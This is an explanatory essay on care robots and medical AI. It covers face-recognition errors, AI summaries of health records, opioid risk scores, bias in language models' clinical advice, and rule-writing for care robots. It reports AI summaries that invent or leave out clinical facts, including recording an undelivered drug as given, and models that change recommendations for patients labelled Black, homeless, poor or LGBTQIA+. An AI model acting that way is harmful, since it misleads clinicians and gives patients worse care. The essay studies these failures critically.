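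The robot then greeted the patient by name and asked for confirmation on the tablet. The answer prevented the robot from loading someone else's progress and updated its picture of the patient, so it could adapt to new glasses or a haircut.

In an earlier four-week trial with 14 people, this method was correct 93.2 per cent of the time, and on an artificial set of 200 people it was correct 65.7 per cent of the time. In the clinic it recognised only 38 per cent of known users and detected 44 per cent of new ones. Face recognition alone mistook most people for new users and recognised 35 per cent of known ones, so the other four cues raised that rate by just three percentage points.

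Age and gender probably could not have helped the robot much in telling the patients apart. The six patients who finished with the personalised robot were all men between 56 and 69, and in tests on photographs, the robot's age estimates had a typical error of about 11 years.

Extra cues can also make a robot more likely to mistake one person for another. In *Multi-modal Open World User Identification* (Irfan, Garcia Ortiz and colleagues, 2021), which describes the method in detail, face recognition alone rarely took a stranger for a known user, because it called most people unknown. Adding the other cues raised both the number of correct recognitions and the chance of mistaken identity. The researchers chose this trade-off when they tuned the program, giving nine-tenths of the weight to recognising people it already knew. In tuning with 100 people, the best threshold let the robot name someone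 on a lead of only a tenth of a percentage point over the runner-up. These settings are reasonable for a robot that says hello and then asks whether it got the name right, but a robot carrying medicines would need very different ones.

Patients smiled when the robot recognised them, sometimes reacted badly when it didn't, and gave the personal features the highest marks for enjoyment. But they rated the personalised robot as less useful than the ordinary one. Irfan and colleagues suspect that the recognition failures were the reason. This is only a plausible guess, because the study had so few patients and the sensors also failed at times.

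*Using a Personalised Socially Assistive Robot for Cardiac Rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes Gomez and colleagues, 2020) describes a 60-year-old man who completed 35 sessions with the robot. Face recognition failed at his first session, when the robot was enrolling him, and because the program learned from each meeting, this failure affected later sessions. Video recordings showed the robot mistaking him for someone else nine times. He reacted negatively to two of these errors, for instance by frowning, and did not react to the other seven. At the end he strongly agreed with the statement "The robot recognises me correctly."

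He may have been polite or cared more about the exercise. Either way, a hospital could not have learned from his answers how often the robot was wrong. His silence did no harm, because the robot asked him to confirm his name and clinicians set the heart-rate limits for each session. In his thirteenth session, the robot called staff when his heart rate passed the critical limit, and he later had another procedure to open an artery. The alarm depended on a chest sensor and the limit a doctor had entered, so it would have worked even if the robot had called him by the wrong name.

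A robot that greets someone by another patient's name reveals that the other patient attends a heart clinic. If the listener confirmed the wrong name by mistake, the robot could go on to mention the other patient's heart-rate trouble. Some patients already worried that they were not recovering well when the robot mentioned their own difficulties. The clinic could have avoided all this by asking patients or staff to enter a name. Irfan and colleagues consider this option but point out that the patients enjoyed being recognised, which is a fair reason to keep the feature in a gym.

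The researchers also suggest adding voice to the robot's cues, though they warn that the clinic's loud music might interfere with speech recognition. The more recent *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* (2026) combines sight, sound and language on a Toyota assistance robot, and tests what happens when any of these changes between the first meeting and the next. After learning about a person from a few observations, the robot could use a single image or sound to recall what that person had told it. The problem is harder when illness causes the change, as when ALS alters a patient's speech and a voice template from admission may match less well each month.

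### The people missing from the tests

These studies mostly tested people who were easy to recognise. The paramedics' patient was an actor playing someone with Alzheimer's disease. The Bogotá study excluded anyone whose sight, hearing or cognitive impairment might stop them from using the system. The photographs in the artificial set of 200 showed people aged 10 to 63, which leaves out most people with dementia. So the results give little evidence of how well such systems would work in a nursing home.

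Face recognition is likely to work less well on patients who are ill or injured. Someone with dementia may have lost weight since enrolment, may not be wearing her dentures, or may not look at the camera when asked. Burns, swelling and bandages can hide the features the software measures, and Misra and colleagues list facial injury among the likely causes of failure. They advise paramedics to try again with different light and angles and, if that fails, to carry on as they would without the app. This advice is sound because an injured patient who goes unrecognised is no worse off than without the app, as long as nobody delays treatment to keep scanning.

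A face recognition program trained mainly on photographs of pale faces may be worse at telling dark-skinned people apart, in which case a single threshold will produce more false matches among them. An average accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose that *f* is one in 100,000 for most patients but ten times higher for one group. In a search of 10,000 people, the chance of at least one false match is then 9.5 per cent for most patients and 63 per cent for that group. A robot or doctor would be more likely to treat patients in that group on the basis of a stranger's history.

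Irfan and colleagues report that their extra cues reduced the bias of the robot's face recognition, but a hospital can't assume the same holds for its own patients. Before buying a system, the hospital should ask for the rates of false matches and false non-matches in each group, measured at the threshold it intends to use.

### Consent and emergencies

Even people who can consent to enrolment do not always know what they are agreeing to. Zola Matuvanga, Paviotti and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Experiences of Health Care Providers Using Iris Scanning*, spoke to 82 participants and staff in an Ebola vaccine trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The trial used iris scans to confirm participants' identities at each visit. Most of the participants were health workers, yet a few believed the scan looked for disease. One midwife had expected to hear the result: "they haven't told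 us, and we haven't asked". Others accepted the scan mainly because they wanted the vaccine, although people who refused the scan could still take part in the trial.

Some participants came to believe that the scanner had weakened their eyesight. The trial recorded no such injury, and the device had met an international safety standard, but opinions of the scan became less favourable over time. The researchers recommend that trials keep explaining what the scan does and that it is safe. One man said he had refused because his picture might end up in a book. The alternative to scanning was an identification number and a stored photograph, so refusing would not have removed that risk.

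A resident with advanced dementia cannot give even this imperfect kind of consent. If she is enrolled anyway, she can't change her face if the database leaks, and she can't ask the home to delete her template later. The usual defence of enrolling her is that she needs the protection more than anyone, because she may answer to any name, and that a relative or legal representative can agree on her behalf where the law allows. This is convincing for a small system that holds one ward's templates and deletes them when people leave. It is much weaker for a large shared database, which exposes her to more false matches and possible leaks without making her any more likely to get the right tablets. A wristband and a nurse who knows her may also be enough to identify her. If she turns away whenever the camera points at her, staff should treat that as an objection, even if she cannot explain it.

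The argument for identifying someone without consent is stronger in an emergency. Doctors already treat unconscious people without asking, because waiting could kill them and most people would want the treatment. Looking up an allergy seems a small intrusion by comparison. If the patient enrolled in advance, there is hardly any conflict, since they signed up for this situation.

If a patient never enrolled in a voluntary database, searching it can only return nothing or the wrong person. To find such patients, a hospital would have to search pictures that people gave for another purpose, such as driving licence photos. Saving one patient does not obviously justify keeping everyone's face searchable. Some people also have good reasons not to be found. A woman who has left a violent husband may still have him listed as her emergency contact, and a call to confirm her identity would reveal to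 him where she is.

A designer could let paramedics read the allergies without calling anyone and have the system delete the new photograph afterwards. Supporters can argue that both would help, but the case for searching still depends on whether the result would change the treatment. It might for a patient with a head injury who may be taking blood thinners. The patient in the Miami simulation needed much the same treatment with or without a name, so the paramedics could have left the search to the hospital.

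## What the record tells a machine about a patient's past

A machine that has identified the patient can open her electronic health record, the digital file of her diagnoses, medicines, test results and notes. In the refusal case, the robot could find most of the information it needs there, including what the tablets are for, whether they made her ill last month, and whether her doctor has agreed that she may skip them. Its only other way to get this information is to ask her. A nurse who has looked after her all week may see that an entry can't be right, but a program will usually act on it.

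### Missing facts and invented ones

Doctors often begin today's note by copying yesterday's and editing it. If a doctor stops a drug on Tuesday and nobody deletes the line about it, Friday's note still lists the drug. Copying also makes notes longer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes grew by 60 per cent in a decade. Hospitals have started using language models to summarise notes, and a robot that needs a patient's history within seconds would probably depend on such a summary.

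Kahl and colleagues studied a summary tool made by Epic, a large American supplier of record systems. In August and September 2024, ten doctors in San Diego tried it on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. They praised it 71 times, reported missing information 46 times and reported false information only five times. One summary failed to mention that a patient was preparing for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. Another gave the wrong severity for a narrowed heart valve. According to the doctor's comment, the narrowing was "severe" in the chart and "moderate" in the summary, but the paper's discussion gives the reverse. The doctor's version is more worrying, because someone reading only the summary might not realise how ill the patient was.

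Doctors could report only the gaps they noticed, so these counts are not error rates. The tool also used an old version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and could handle only 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at a time, so for one patient it covered just two notes. A newer model can process far more of the record and should avoid some of these omissions.

An AI summary of a patient's record can leave out clinically meaningful information. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, to summarise 25 hospital stays, and built a program to find what the summaries had missed. They first had a language model mark which sentences in the notes from 5,000 earlier stays had been used in the doctor's final summary, then trained a smaller model to predict those choices from the notes alone. For each new AI summary, the program picks the 100 sentences that a doctor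 was most likely to have used, and a language model checks which of them are missing. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each stay. On average, 5.6 of the ten were omissions that at least one clinician considered clinically meaningful.

Requiring both clinicians to agree would have given a lower figure, though reviewing more than ten candidates might have revealed more gaps. The clinicians also did not review summaries written by doctors, who leave things out too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that did compare the two. It found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36, so many of the omissions were probably minor.

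Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. A reader can check a suspicious claim by looking for it in the notes, but to find an omission she has to read all the notes, about 580 sentences per stay in Lin and colleagues' data, and decide what matters. Their program does this for 13 cents a summary or less, but it learned what matters from summaries that doctors wrote. One doctor in San Diego complained that a summary had left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although her medication for it had changed. If doctors have often left such conditions out of their own summaries, a program trained on those summaries is unlikely to flag the omission.

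Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Kahl and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 47 per cent of emergency department summaries omitted something relevant. Another they cite counted sentences rather than whole summaries, and found an omission rate of 3.45 per cent and an invention rate of 1.47 per cent. If each sentence has a 1.47 per cent chance of being an invention, a summary of 30 sentences has a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one. Error rates also depend on the task and the model. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports invention rates of 23 to 25 per cent in summaries of operations to remove clots after a stroke. Nearly half of those inventions concerned which side the blood vessel was on.

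The newest comparison with doctors is more reassuring. In April 2025, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital judged 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair a language model had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that they found the summaries about equally correct, and the AI versions more concise but less complete. Two clinicians reviewed each pair. Both trusted 95.5 per cent of the doctors' summaries and 85.3 per cent of the AI ones, and both rejected 3.1 per cent of the AI ones.

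A small mistake about a medicine could matter a lot in the refusal case. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined AI summaries of phone calls about patients with heart attacks. Several times, a doctor had said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. If a summary made the same mistake about the tablets on the robot's tray, the patient's file would show that she had taken them. The robot would not come back at ten o'clock, and her doctor would not know there was a refusal to discuss.

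Human review catches some of these errors. The audit of emergency department drafts found one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, but the least experienced left it in. A robot that reads the finished note has even less information to check it against.

### Prescriptions for two dogs

A record can be accurate in every line and still describe someone other than the patient, even when staff open the right file. In July 2020 a 32-year-old student in Michigan went to hospital in severe pain from endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) calls her by her middle name, Kathryn. On her fourth day in hospital, a member of staff told her that she would get no more opioids because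 of the high scores in her chart, and the hospital sent her home still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare.

NarxCare is a program that uses state prescription registries to calculate how likely a patient is to misuse drugs such as opioids. According to the Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare*, its basic scores depend on the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the doses, and how far prescriptions overlap, with recent activity counting for more. Kathryn owned two elderly rescue dogs, both with anxiety and one also with epilepsy. Their vets had prescribed opioids, sedatives and barbiturates. Such prescriptions go under the owner's name, so in the registry Kathryn apparently looked like someone collecting large doses from many doctors. In 2019, twenty American states required vets to report their opioid prescriptions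 to a central database, according to a Penn Medicine news release.

Kathryn worked out this explanation herself, and no one has published a recalculation of her score without the dogs' prescriptions. She also took a sedative for post-traumatic stress disorder, and taking it with opioids carries a real risk. Appriss, which then sold NarxCare, told WIRED that it was "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to raise a patient's scores. That may be true, but patients who don't know they have a score can't report errors in it.

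Serious illness probably distorts these scores more often than pets do. WIRED cites a study in which 20 per cent of the patients most likely to look like "doctor shoppers" had cancer, and cancer patients often see several specialists. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a 34-year-old woman with chronic pain says that her operations and her many doctors seem to count against her. Appriss has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that its program focuses on rapid changes and gives less weight to prescriptions that have been stable for years. That should help someone with a long-standing condition, but someone newly diagnosed with cancer will have many rapid changes in their record.

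Bamboo Health, which now sells NarxCare, says that the reports list only drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, and that nobody should refuse treatment on the basis of a report alone. Kathryn's hospital seems to have refused treatment on roughly that basis. Doctors told WIRED that this happens because most states require them to consult the registry, and they fear prosecution if they prescribe to someone with a high score. Under that pressure, doctors can easily let a score meant as advice determine whether they treat a patient.

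Such scores may be of little use. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports on a study of a rival score, made by Epic. The program had flagged 185, or 8 per cent, of the 2,362 patients who later had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid addiction. It correctly classified 99.7 per cent of low-risk patients, but since these outcomes are rare, a program that called everybody low-risk would also have been right nearly all the time.

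A robot like Alter-Ego, which sends patients' pain scores to the nurses, could face this conflict at the bedside. Kathryn's pain score would have supported giving her more medication, and her NarxCare score would have supported giving her less. The robot could not resolve the conflict just by comparing the two scores, because her NarxCare score partly reflected prescriptions for her dogs.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

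Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure something easier. In the best known medical case, American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing time and earlier appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) why this went wrong. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Using predicted costs to judge need therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black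 patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. That autumn, New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's owner, UnitedHealth, demanding that it stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. The episode is partly encouraging, because the designers could repair the program once someone had checked what it was predicting.

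The same mistake is easy to make with a robot that brings medicines. A hospital wants to know whether the robot helps patients, but it is easier to count the tablets they swallow. If engineers tune the robot to raise that number, it will learn to press people who refuse, including the woman whose doctor agreed that she could skip the drug.

### The same illness with a different label

Some information is correct and belongs to the right patient but should not affect the decision. A patient's income, for example, has no bearing on whether her headache needs a scan. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether nine language models follow this rule, using 1,000 emergency cases. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget. The researchers gave each model 32 versions of every case, all with the same medical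 details. One version had no social description, and the other 31 added labels for characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexuality. The models produced over 1.7 million recommendations in total.

The labels changed the models' recommendations. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They more often offered scans to patients labelled as rich, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests.

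*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times more often than for other groups. Omar and colleagues' own abstract instead compares the recommendations with how often an assessment was clinically indicated, and only for certain subgroups. Neither comparison shows how many patients were affected, since six times as often could mean 6 per cent of patients rather than 1 per cent, or 60 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

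Extra care does not always help the patient. A man with chest pain who sees a psychiatrist first may wait longer for the test he needs. In the refusal case, a machine might treat the patient's irritation as a psychiatric symptom if it finds "homeless" in her record, whereas it would come back after her programme if it found "retired teacher".

The experiment used written cases rather than real patients, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Some labels also have legitimate uses. A homeless patient, for example, may have nowhere to keep insulin cold. But the researchers compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements, and such practical reasons are unlikely to explain why income would affect who gets a scan. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found similar problems in a different society. One of them, Qwen, suggested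 that women needed less pain medication than men and that hospitals should transfer uninsured patients more often.

Telling a model to be fair helps only in part. According to UCSF's summary, prompting reduced the bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, one of the nine models. A hospital that gave the model such an instruction would still get unfair answers in many cases.

### Why deleting a field is not enough

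In Obermeyer's case, the program disadvantaged Black patients even though it did not use race as an input, so removing race, income and similar details before the machine reads the file may not solve the problem.

A machine can often infer facts about a patient that it was not given. For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained programs on X-rays labelled with the race that patients had reported for themselves. On new chest X-rays, the programs distinguished the racial groups with a score of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists cannot identify race from X-rays. Differences in body size or disease did not explain the result. The programs succeeded even on images filtered so heavily that a human expert could not tell they were X-rays.

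A machine can infer from a patient's record that the patient probably belongs to a group the record does not name. Suppose one patient in five belongs to the group, so the odds for any given patient are 1 to 4. The record contains five facts, such as a postcode, a type of insurance and a preferred language, and each is twice as common inside the group as outside. As in record linkage, each fact multiplies the odds, so the five together raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because postcode and insurance tend to go together. Even so, a clerk deciding what to delete would not think that any one of the five facts revealed the group.

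A machine can disadvantage a group of patients without working out who belongs to it. It may have learned that patients with a particular postcode and type of insurance usually get fewer scans, and then recommend fewer scans for them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested for indirect effects of this kind in language models that decided how urgently patients needed treatment. The researchers described patients using 32 such characteristics, each in a positive and a negative version, and found discriminatory behaviour.

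Deleting details such as sex and race from the record can also do harm. Doctors need to know a patient's sex to interpret some test results, and a hospital that doesn't record race cannot find out whether its programs treat Black patients worse. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they could compare patients' race with the scores. Hospitals would do better to keep such details for checking programs and, before buying one, to repeat Omar's experiment on it by changing only the label and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

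### Culture as a starting guess

Some of a patient's relevant history predates the first diagnosis. Where people grew up affects how they like to be greeted, what they eat, what they want to talk about, and sometimes which medicines they will take. A Hindu patient may refuse a capsule because its gelatin comes from cattle, and a robot without this information may report her as uncooperative.

CARESSES, a European and Japanese research project, tried to give robots some of this knowledge. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the approach in care homes in England and Japan, using Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about 120 centimetres tall. The team built separate databases for English, Indian and Japanese culture. The robot loaded the one for the culture the resident identified with and used it to make initial guesses about them. With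 an English resident, it might wave and bring up football, Hollywood films or the Second World War.

In the second week, the robot adjusted to the individual. If the resident said he disliked football, it stored the answer and tried other sports. It also applied what it learned to related subjects. If he liked sumo wrestling, for example, it raised its estimate that he would enjoy other parts of Japanese culture. A second version of the robot, used for comparison, stored individual answers but did not apply them to related subjects. It had a smaller, general database and no information about the resident's culture, so it might greet an English resident with a bow and ask whether he liked Bollywood films.

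*The CARESSES study protocol* planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture. In the end 33 took part fully, and only three of them were Japanese. Those who received a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. The clearest result was on a scale of emotional wellbeing from 0 to 100:

| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural knowledge | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
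| Robot with the general database | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the group with the culturally informed robot and the group with no robot was statistically significant (*p* = .019). However, most of it came from the fall in the group without a robot, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of those residents may have felt low because their neighbours got one and they didn't. The researchers compared these two groups on 12 measures. Twelve independent tests at the usual threshold have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. These measures overlap, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a single significant result among 12 is weak evidence.

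We learn even less about culture from the trial. The two robots did not differ significantly on any measure. After two weeks, residents rated the informed robot's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the other robot's at 21.3, although the other robot might have greeted them with a bow and asked about Bollywood. Company and entertainment may have helped residents more than the cultural database did.

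Critics can fairly call this stereotyping. An 85-year-old Englishwoman may dislike football and not want to discuss the war, and "Indian culture" covers more than a billion people with many languages and religions. The robot can also stereotype someone in a new way when it extrapolates from what it learns, since it makes a string of further guesses from one friendly remark about sumo.

The designers' answer is partly that the program treats culture as a first guess and drops it when the resident disagrees. The residents also named their own culture, so nobody assigned it by surname or skin colour. A robot without cultural knowledge still has to open the conversation somehow, and the comparison robot did so with a bow, which was a less accurate assumption.

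This is a good answer for small talk, where a wrong guess causes only brief irritation. It also depends on residents correcting the robot, and some won't. The man in the Bogotá heart clinic let the robot call him by the wrong name seven times without reacting. With medicines, a cultural guess should lead only to a question. The robot may ask a patient whether she minds gelatin, but it should not withhold a gelatin capsule because her file lists her as "Indian", or treat her refusal as religious when the tablets have made her sick. CARESSES avoided this problem because the team left out medication reminders on ethical grounds.

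### What to remember and what to forget

A patient may want a machine to know less about her than it could. Someone who recovered from addiction twenty years ago may not want every doctor to read about it, and someone who survived an assault may not want a robot to have it on file. Both have good reason, given the evidence on labels and risk scores. One example is the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that the pain specialist Lynn Webster published in 2005. WIRED reports that Webster had found a study in which sexual abuse tripled girls' later risk of addiction, so he made a history of abuse count towards the score, but only for women, because he had found no similar study of boys. A woman who answered honestly could therefore look like a worse candidate for pain relief than a man with the same past. Webster says he meant the tool to show who needed closer attention and never intended it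 as a reason to refuse treatment.

Leaving such facts out of the record can also harm patients. Some patients who have overcome addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. If the record doesn't mention it, a doctor may wonder why opioid painkillers aren't working and raise the dose. A woman who was attacked in her sleep may panic if a robot rolls up to her bed in the dark, and staff who don't know her history may mistake her panic for confusion.

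A robot often needs an instruction more than the history behind it. The file can include an instruction to switch on the light, speak from the doorway and wait for an answer, while the treating doctor keeps the reason in a part of the record that the robot does not read. The patient loses little by this, and she no longer has to trust everyone who can open the robot's logs. A nurse who sees an unusual instruction may still guess the reason. The method also fails for naltrexone, because anyone who prescribes painkillers has to know that the patient takes it, and that reveals the addiction.

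Robots that work with the same patients for months raise the question of how long to keep what they learn. The Bogotá robot compared each exercise session with the one before, and patients enjoyed this, though some worried when it brought up their difficulties. By contrast, *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robot that learns about a person only during a task and then deletes what it learned.

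The design is for robots in public places, including hospitals, that have to choose between two people who want help at once. Each user fills in an ethical profile in an app, ranking from 1 to 5 how much precedence the robot should give to different kinds of people. Users can also choose whether to state their own circumstances. In the paper's example, the robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy.

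The robot judges each request by the other person's values. It adds up the ranks that apply:

| Circumstance | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Small child (Alice) | 4 | 5 |
| Urgency (Alice) | 3 | 3 |
| Old age (Bob) | 2 | 4 |

Because Bob interrupted, the robot presents his case first. By Alice's ranks, his age scores 2 and her own two circumstances score 7, so her side rejects the request. The robot then presents Alice's circumstances to Bob's side one at a time. If it starts with the child, that scores 5 by Bob's ranks against 4 for his own age, so his side accepts. Alice keeps the robot without it having to reveal to Bob's side that she is in a hurry. When neither side accepts, the robot uses a simple rule such as first come, first served.

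Reichert and colleagues tested the program in simulation with ten invented users. They worked out by hand what should happen in 90 encounters, and the program gave the same answer every time, usually in well under two seconds. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that patients would accept them or could express what they care about in six numbers. The researchers say that tests with real people are still to come. The deletion covers only the data on the robot. Users enter their profiles through an app that belongs to the robot's provider, so the provider presumably keeps a copy, and a patient who wants privacy would need to know what happens to it.

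A robot that takes strangers to the pharmacy can delete its memory of them, but this works badly on a ward. If a ward robot wipes its memory after each round, it will have no record that a patient who refuses her tablets today also refused them on the previous two days. A doctor should hear about three refusals in a row, and a patient with dementia cannot be relied on to mention them. The robot should therefore write the refusal in her medical record, where the nurses can see and correct it, and delete the rest of the conversation. Her reason for refusing is harder to handle. If she says that the tablets remind her of a place where someone hurt her, her doctor could use that to find her another drug, but the robot should ask her before passing it on.

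## Rules written in advance for care robots

A robot that has identified the right patient and has an accurate record of her past may still need an instruction for what to do when she refuses her tablets. People can write that instruction before the robot is deployed, in a form that nurses, lawyers and patients can read and debate. Researchers at the University of York call such instructions SLEEC rules, because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. Each rule states how the robot should respond to an event and lists the exceptions.

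### From a principle to a rule

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), Townsend, Paterson and colleagues start from principles few people would reject. They take W. D. Ross's list of duties, add others such as autonomy and privacy from medical ethics and law, and deliberately leave them unranked.

The principle "respect autonomy" does not specify what a robot should do, so the rule writers look for something observable to stand in for it, such as consent. They then compare these stand-ins with the robot's abilities. They can write a rule about a patient who says no if the robot can recognise speech, for example, but a rule about an undressed patient needs a camera or some other sensor. The comparison also reveals abilities that could do harm. The robot in their example helps people get dressed at home and can call a support team by voice or video. Video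 might show the team a half-dressed patient, so if a patient is distressed, their draft rule allows a video call only when the patient is fully dressed.

A rule has a trigger, a response and often a time limit. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example for a robot that supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When it is mealtime, the robot must tell the user within ten minutes, unless she is occupied, in which case it reminds her later. The "unless" clause is a defeater, an exception that cancels or changes what the rule requires.

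If applied to tablets instead of the meal, this rule would suit the patient who is angry about her television programme. The robot would still need to recognise that watching television counts as being occupied, and the rule does not specify how long "later" is.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, a later paper from York, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) write a rule for when a user refuses medication. They separate critical drugs, such as insulin for a diabetic, from non-critical ones, such as vitamins. If the user refuses a non-critical drug, the robot does not give it, unless she has refused it a set number of times, in which case the robot reports this to a human supervisor. Somebody has to choose that number and sort the drugs into the two groups, and a moderately important drug doesn't clearly belong in either.

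In the researchers' scheme, people make the moral choice beforehand and the robot carries it out. The researchers don't claim that the robot solves any of these problems. They also decline to say that preventing harm always matters more than the patient's autonomy, because the harm may be trivial and the interference with the patient serious.

### The curtains, clause by clause

The York group's standard example is a rule for a dressing robot. In the first draft of the rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, and nobody would object if she were dressed.

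If the user is undressed when she asks the robot to open the curtains, people outside might see her. The rule writers therefore add a first defeater, an exception under which the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. This protects her privacy by refusing a direct request that the basic rule required the robot to carry out.

The refusal may upset her badly. When the writers check the new rule for fresh problems, they find this one and add a second defeater: unless she is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains after all. The second defeater reverses the first, and the robot is back to doing what she asked:

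| User's state | Robot's action | Clause that decides | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains | Basic rule | Nothing |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Keeps them closed and explains | First defeater | Autonomy |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens the curtains | Second defeater | Privacy |

For each defeater, Townsend and colleagues record which principles gain and which lose, so anyone who disagrees can see which clause to attack.

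Under this rule, the robot opens the curtains for a woman who screams but not for a calm woman who is in her own home and doesn't mind being seen. Over time, this could teach people to scream. People can also normally waive their own privacy, so the rule obviously needs a clause in which the robot asks the woman whether she is sure. The example is meant to demonstrate a method that has room for this clause, but several specialists wrote the rule without including it.

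Other exceptions are easy to miss. The researchers suggest one for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody could see in. Under another of their rules, the robot closes the curtains before dressing someone, unless the flat is on the third floor or higher. That exception fails if a tower block across the street overlooks the flat.

Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters will ever be complete, and quote Alan Turing to that effect. Their answer is to keep the list open, so that people can add a clause when a new case turns up, and to stop writing when another round no longer makes anyone more confident in the rule. This is how hospitals revise their own protocols, and it is sensible as far as it goes. But a new case turns up when the robot has already met a patient whom the rule did not fit. (Some philosophers argue that no set of rules could ever be enough for care.)

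### Checking the rules against each other

A rule that looks reasonable alone may clash with another. Before a computer can find such clashes, researchers have to give each rule an exact logical meaning. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) analysed how the rules work as sentences and translated them into a form that standard logic programs can process. The York group uses its own language and a tool called SLEEC-TK, which compares the rules in pairs and takes their timing into account.

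Calinescu and colleagues show how two rules for a home robot can conflict. If the smoke alarm goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If the robot finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

Suppose a man falls at noon and says that he doesn't want anyone to come. The robot may not call before 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm goes off, so the robot must call by 12:03. It can't obey both rules, however well it is built. With these time limits, the rules conflict whenever the alarm starts less than two minutes after the fall.

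The researchers suggest shortening the ban on calls to one minute, so that it ends at 12:01 and leaves the robot two minutes to call. This removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the man's refusal when there is no fire, because the robot has to respect it for one minute instead of four. It would be better to keep the longer ban and add a defeater for smoke. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe the robot in operation, which has much the same effect.

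The tools also check for redundant rules, which are obeyed whenever another rule is obeyed. A rule requiring a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, for example, would add nothing to the two-minute rule. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but someone who later relaxes the two-minute limit may not notice that the five-minute limit still applies.

A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules at once for bad outcomes they fail to prevent and necessary actions they make impossible. It found a necessary action blocked by the rule about falls. The rule forbids the robot to call for help without the person's agreement, so it would leave an unconscious person, who cannot agree, on the floor. The repair limits the ban to people who are responsive. The robot then needs a new way to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers.

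A robot may be too slow to follow even sound rules. The York tools can test a detailed model of a robot's behaviour, and Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes its current job before dealing with an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot called for help after five minutes instead of four.

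These checks are valuable because people are bad at spotting a conflict between rules that depends on two events a minute apart. But a checker only compares the rules with one another and with the dangers and purposes the writers have listed. It can't determine whether four minutes is too long to leave an injured man on the floor.

### Nine rules for a rehabilitation robot

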